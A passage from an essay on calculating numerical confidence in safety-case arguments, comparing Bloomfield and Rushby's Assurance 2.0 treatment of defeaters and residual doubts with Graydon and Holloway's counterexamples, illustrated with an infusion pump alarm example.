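This makes 0.76 a valid lower limit but a poor estimate. We got the same figure for D1 (the silent stoppage) at a probability of 0.2, although D1 would refute the claim and D2 would only remove its support. Under the product rule, the alarm claim passes a threshold of 0.9 only if D2's probability is below about 0.05, the same limit as for D1. Under total probability, the limit for D2 is about 0.11.

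An estimate that is too low does little harm if the only question is whether to accept the pump, but it does more when developers use the figures to decide what to work on. Confirming the software version appears to raise confidence by 0.19 under the product rule, compared with 0.09 under total probability. Developers who rely on the product rule could therefore prioritize a version check over work that would help more.

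The same simplification distorts the example about unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in the sideclaim that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse. They multiply 99.5% by this 90% to get 89.5% and conclude that diversity adds little in this case. But testing alone gave 95%, so favourable evidence from a second method has apparently made the claim less certain. If the methods overlap completely, testing alone still gives 95%, so the total probability is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

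Whether a confidence can be calculated also depends on how developers record a doubt. The alarm claim is unsupported if they record D2 as an open defeater, but if they record it as a sideclaim that the assessors accept as true with a confidence of 0.8, the alarm claim remains true, with a confidence of 0.76. Bloomfield and Rushby set no minimum confidence for counting a claim as true, and their own examples calculate with sideclaims at 0.9 and 0.85. This would weaken a reply from them that a sideclaim with a one in five chance of being false should not be called true.

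### The arithmetic of residual doubts

Residual doubts stay in the case after the logical check, so the calculation has to deal with them somehow. Besides uncertain events and the mistakes of reviewers, they can stand for something missing from a step that nobody has identified, or for a general worry that nobody can attach to a particular place. (Bloomfield and Rushby now call all of these "residual concerns", because their formulas use "doubt" for 1 minus confidence.)

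The simplest option is for the calculation to ignore residual doubts, as the logical check does. This means assuming with complete confidence that they won't matter. The developers justify that assumption by showing that the risks, individually and together, are below the threshold for concern.

Alternatively, the assessor can give a residual doubt its own number, representing their confidence that it will have no impact, and carry this number up the argument tree in the usual way. A written explanation should cover the likelihood of harm, its maximum severity and, if the circumstance can recur, the number of instances.

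Suppose reviewers have dismissed some warnings from static analysis, and each dismissal has a 0.001 probability of hiding a bug that matters. Ten dismissals give a total doubt of at most 0.01, and a hundred give at most 0.1. If confidence in the claim would otherwise be 0.95, multiplying it by 0.99 gives about 0.94, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives about 0.86. The claim passes a threshold of 0.9 in the first case and fails in the second, although each dismissal is just as likely to hide a bug in both. If the assessors had ignored the warnings, they would have reported 0.95 both times.

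Bloomfield and Rushby derived a more general limit in 2022. If the logical structure of an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if a step overlooked something, the evidence misled the assessors or the reasoning in a step was unsound. This gives:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(something overlooked) + P(misleading evidence) + P(unsound reasoning)

The three terms on the right are the total probabilities of the residual doubts of each kind. Their sum is a valid limit even if the doubts share a cause, such as one careless reviewer who dismissed all the warnings. But it requires the developers to have identified every residual doubt. The last term should be small, since developers are not allowed to leave a suspicion that a step is wrong.

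Bloomfield and Rushby see some merit in recording small, systematic doubts separately rather than slightly lowering the confidence in each piece of evidence, because a hundred slight reductions are easy to overlook. This seems right, especially since the developers may later remove the whole group of doubts by buying a better analysis tool.

The criteria for accepting a doubt measure risk rather than truth, so severity also complicates the numerical confidence. If assessors raise their "confidence that the doubt will have no impact" because the impact would be small, the result at the top of the tree is no longer the probability that the claim is true. It would be clearer to carry the probability of the doubt up the tree and apply severity at the end, as the formula for overall risk does.

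### Graydon and Holloway's critique and the reply

Graydon and Holloway published their study of twelve methods as a NASA report in 2016, and a shorter version appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in 2017. For each method, they tried to reproduce the example its designers had used to present it, then changed some of the inputs or the argument to see whether the answer still made sense. Reusing the designers' weights and rules reduced the risk that they would blame a method for their own mistakes in applying it. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods.

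One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues that uses Dempster-Shafer theory to calculate how sufficient the evidence is for a safety claim. The argument covers 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard so that it weighed strongly against the claim that the hazard had been eliminated. They then combined 19 of the others into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

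| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, favourable evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, adverse evidence about one | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same system, with 19 hazards combined into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The adverse evidence barely changes the second result, so an assessor could accept the system without investigating that evidence. The third argument would fail, although it describes the same system.

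Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. Its claim is that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.460% confidence in safety. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gives 89.996%, and lowering it to 0.1% gives 86.404%. Somebody who is almost certain that the hazard analysis missed something would therefore still be 86% confident that the system is safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby's reply gives the lowest input as 0.01%, but the published results fit 0.1%.)

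Bloomfield and Rushby reply that neither problem can arise in Assurance 2.0. Adverse evidence would lead to a defeater, which the developers would have to resolve before anyone calculated confidence. A sideclaim with almost no support could not count as true, so the argument would fail the logical check. Even if an assessor carried on, multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim would bring the overall confidence close to zero. With 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, their method gives 76.5% when confidence in the hazard list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

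This reply answers the hazard-list example well. Multiplying may give too low a figure, but it makes the claim depend on the list. The reply also deals with strong adverse evidence, if somebody notices it and records a defeater.

The combination works less well for a subclaim that is merely weak. Suppose 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims have a confidence of 0.99 and the last has 0.7, and the assessors accept all of them as true. The average is still about 0.98, while the old product rule gives about 0.58, a much clearer warning. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities will help assessors find such a subclaim, but assessors will find it only by looking at the individual figures.

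Graydon and Holloway also object that an average can depend on how finely the developers divide an argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, replace the stronger one, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because someone who divides a test campaign into ten parts will have less confidence in each part than in the whole campaign. That is true of dividing evidence, but it doesn't follow for dividing a claim, since a claim about a whole hazard implies the claim about each part, which therefore deserves at least as much confidence. A better answer is to weight the subclaims by risk. If the ten smaller subclaims share the original's half of the risk, each has a weight of 0.05 and the average is still 72.5%.

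Graydon and Holloway mainly concluded that nobody had shown that these methods give trustworthy results when ordinary safety analysts use them, and they put the burden of proof on the designers. Surviving the known counterexamples is an achievement, but Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence such as an experiment or a study of past systems. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their rules are simple and rest on familiar probability theory, and they give worked examples. They also acknowledge that few practitioners have shown much enthusiasm for numerical methods. In the 19 interviews that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites, only one respondent viewed them positively.

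### The knowledge behind a probability

A correct formula still carries over any errors in its inputs. Hafver and colleagues object that a number doesn't show how it was reached, so they conclude that assessors must also judge the strength of the knowledge behind it. They adapted their criteria for strong knowledge from risk assessment, where Terje Aven and others also ask whether people understand the phenomena well and whether their models are known to predict well.

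D2's probability of 0.2 might come from records showing that one in five test sessions at this company used an outdated version, or a reviewer might have chosen it because it sounded suitably cautious. The confidence in the alarm claim is 0.86 in either case. But a reviewer without records might change 0.2 to 0.02 or 0.7 after talking to one technician, while a reviewer with good records would need a better reason to change it.

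Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their inputs are subjective and recommend reaching them by consensus and rational methods of assessment. This should produce better numbers, but a manager who sees only the top figure still can't tell how well founded the numbers are. A tool could mark every claim that depends on a weakly supported figure, which would be crude but would help her see where to ask questions.

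A probability range might partly convey how much the reviewer knows about D2. If she can say only that D2's probability is between 0.02 and 0.7, confidence in the alarm lies between about 0.94 and 0.64, so the middle figure means little. But she may have guessed the limits of the range too, so someone still has to describe in words what she knows.

### Resolving defeaters first or grading them

The argument for resolving defeaters before calculating is strongest when they are easy to investigate. If somebody can look up the software version, there is little reason to carry 0.86 up the tree first. The probability of an uninvestigated doubt also tends to rest on weak knowledge, so the calculation would depend most on guesses where checking would be most useful.

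Developers also have an interest in the outcome. If an open defeater only lowers confidence in the top claim from 0.94 to 0.92 and the threshold is 0.9, they may never investigate it. A strict rule removes that option. It also means that an engineer whose concern is hard to quantify doesn't have to defend a probability before anyone takes the concern seriously.

The case for grading is stronger when D2 arises with the pump already in use, because the hospital can't decide from the status "unsupported" alone whether to withdraw it. Suppose replacing the pump with closer monitoring by nurses would harm patients in 300 of every 100,000 stoppages. With the risks assumed earlier, and treating confidence in the alarm claim as confidence in the whole argument, a confidence of 0.86 gives a risk of about 141 in 100,000, so the hospital should probably keep using the pump while somebody checks the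 version. If the confidence were 0.5, the risk would be about 500 in 100,000 and monitoring by nurses would be safer.

The runtime updates in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* and the opinions that Herd and colleagues calculate for incomplete arguments suit this situation better than a strict order does. Grading also helps with doubts that nobody can resolve, since waiting to resolve them may mean never calculating anything.

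Assurance 2.0 already allows some grading of confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report, a claim with an open defeater has zero confidence under a strict assessment. But their software lets users leave the confidence unchanged, set it to zero or choose a value in between, so that developers can see how far a problem might spread. The ban on open defeaters therefore applies mainly to the final assessment.

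The two approaches conflict most over which decisions can be based on a confidence figure. A hospital could keep the strict rule's protection when buying pumps by refusing any with an open defeater, however high the confidence figure, and still grade doubts to decide which to investigate first or what to do about pumps already on the wards. But somebody has to set a deadline for resolving doubts about a pump in use, since otherwise the hospital could keep it on the wards for years based on a temporary figure of 0.86.
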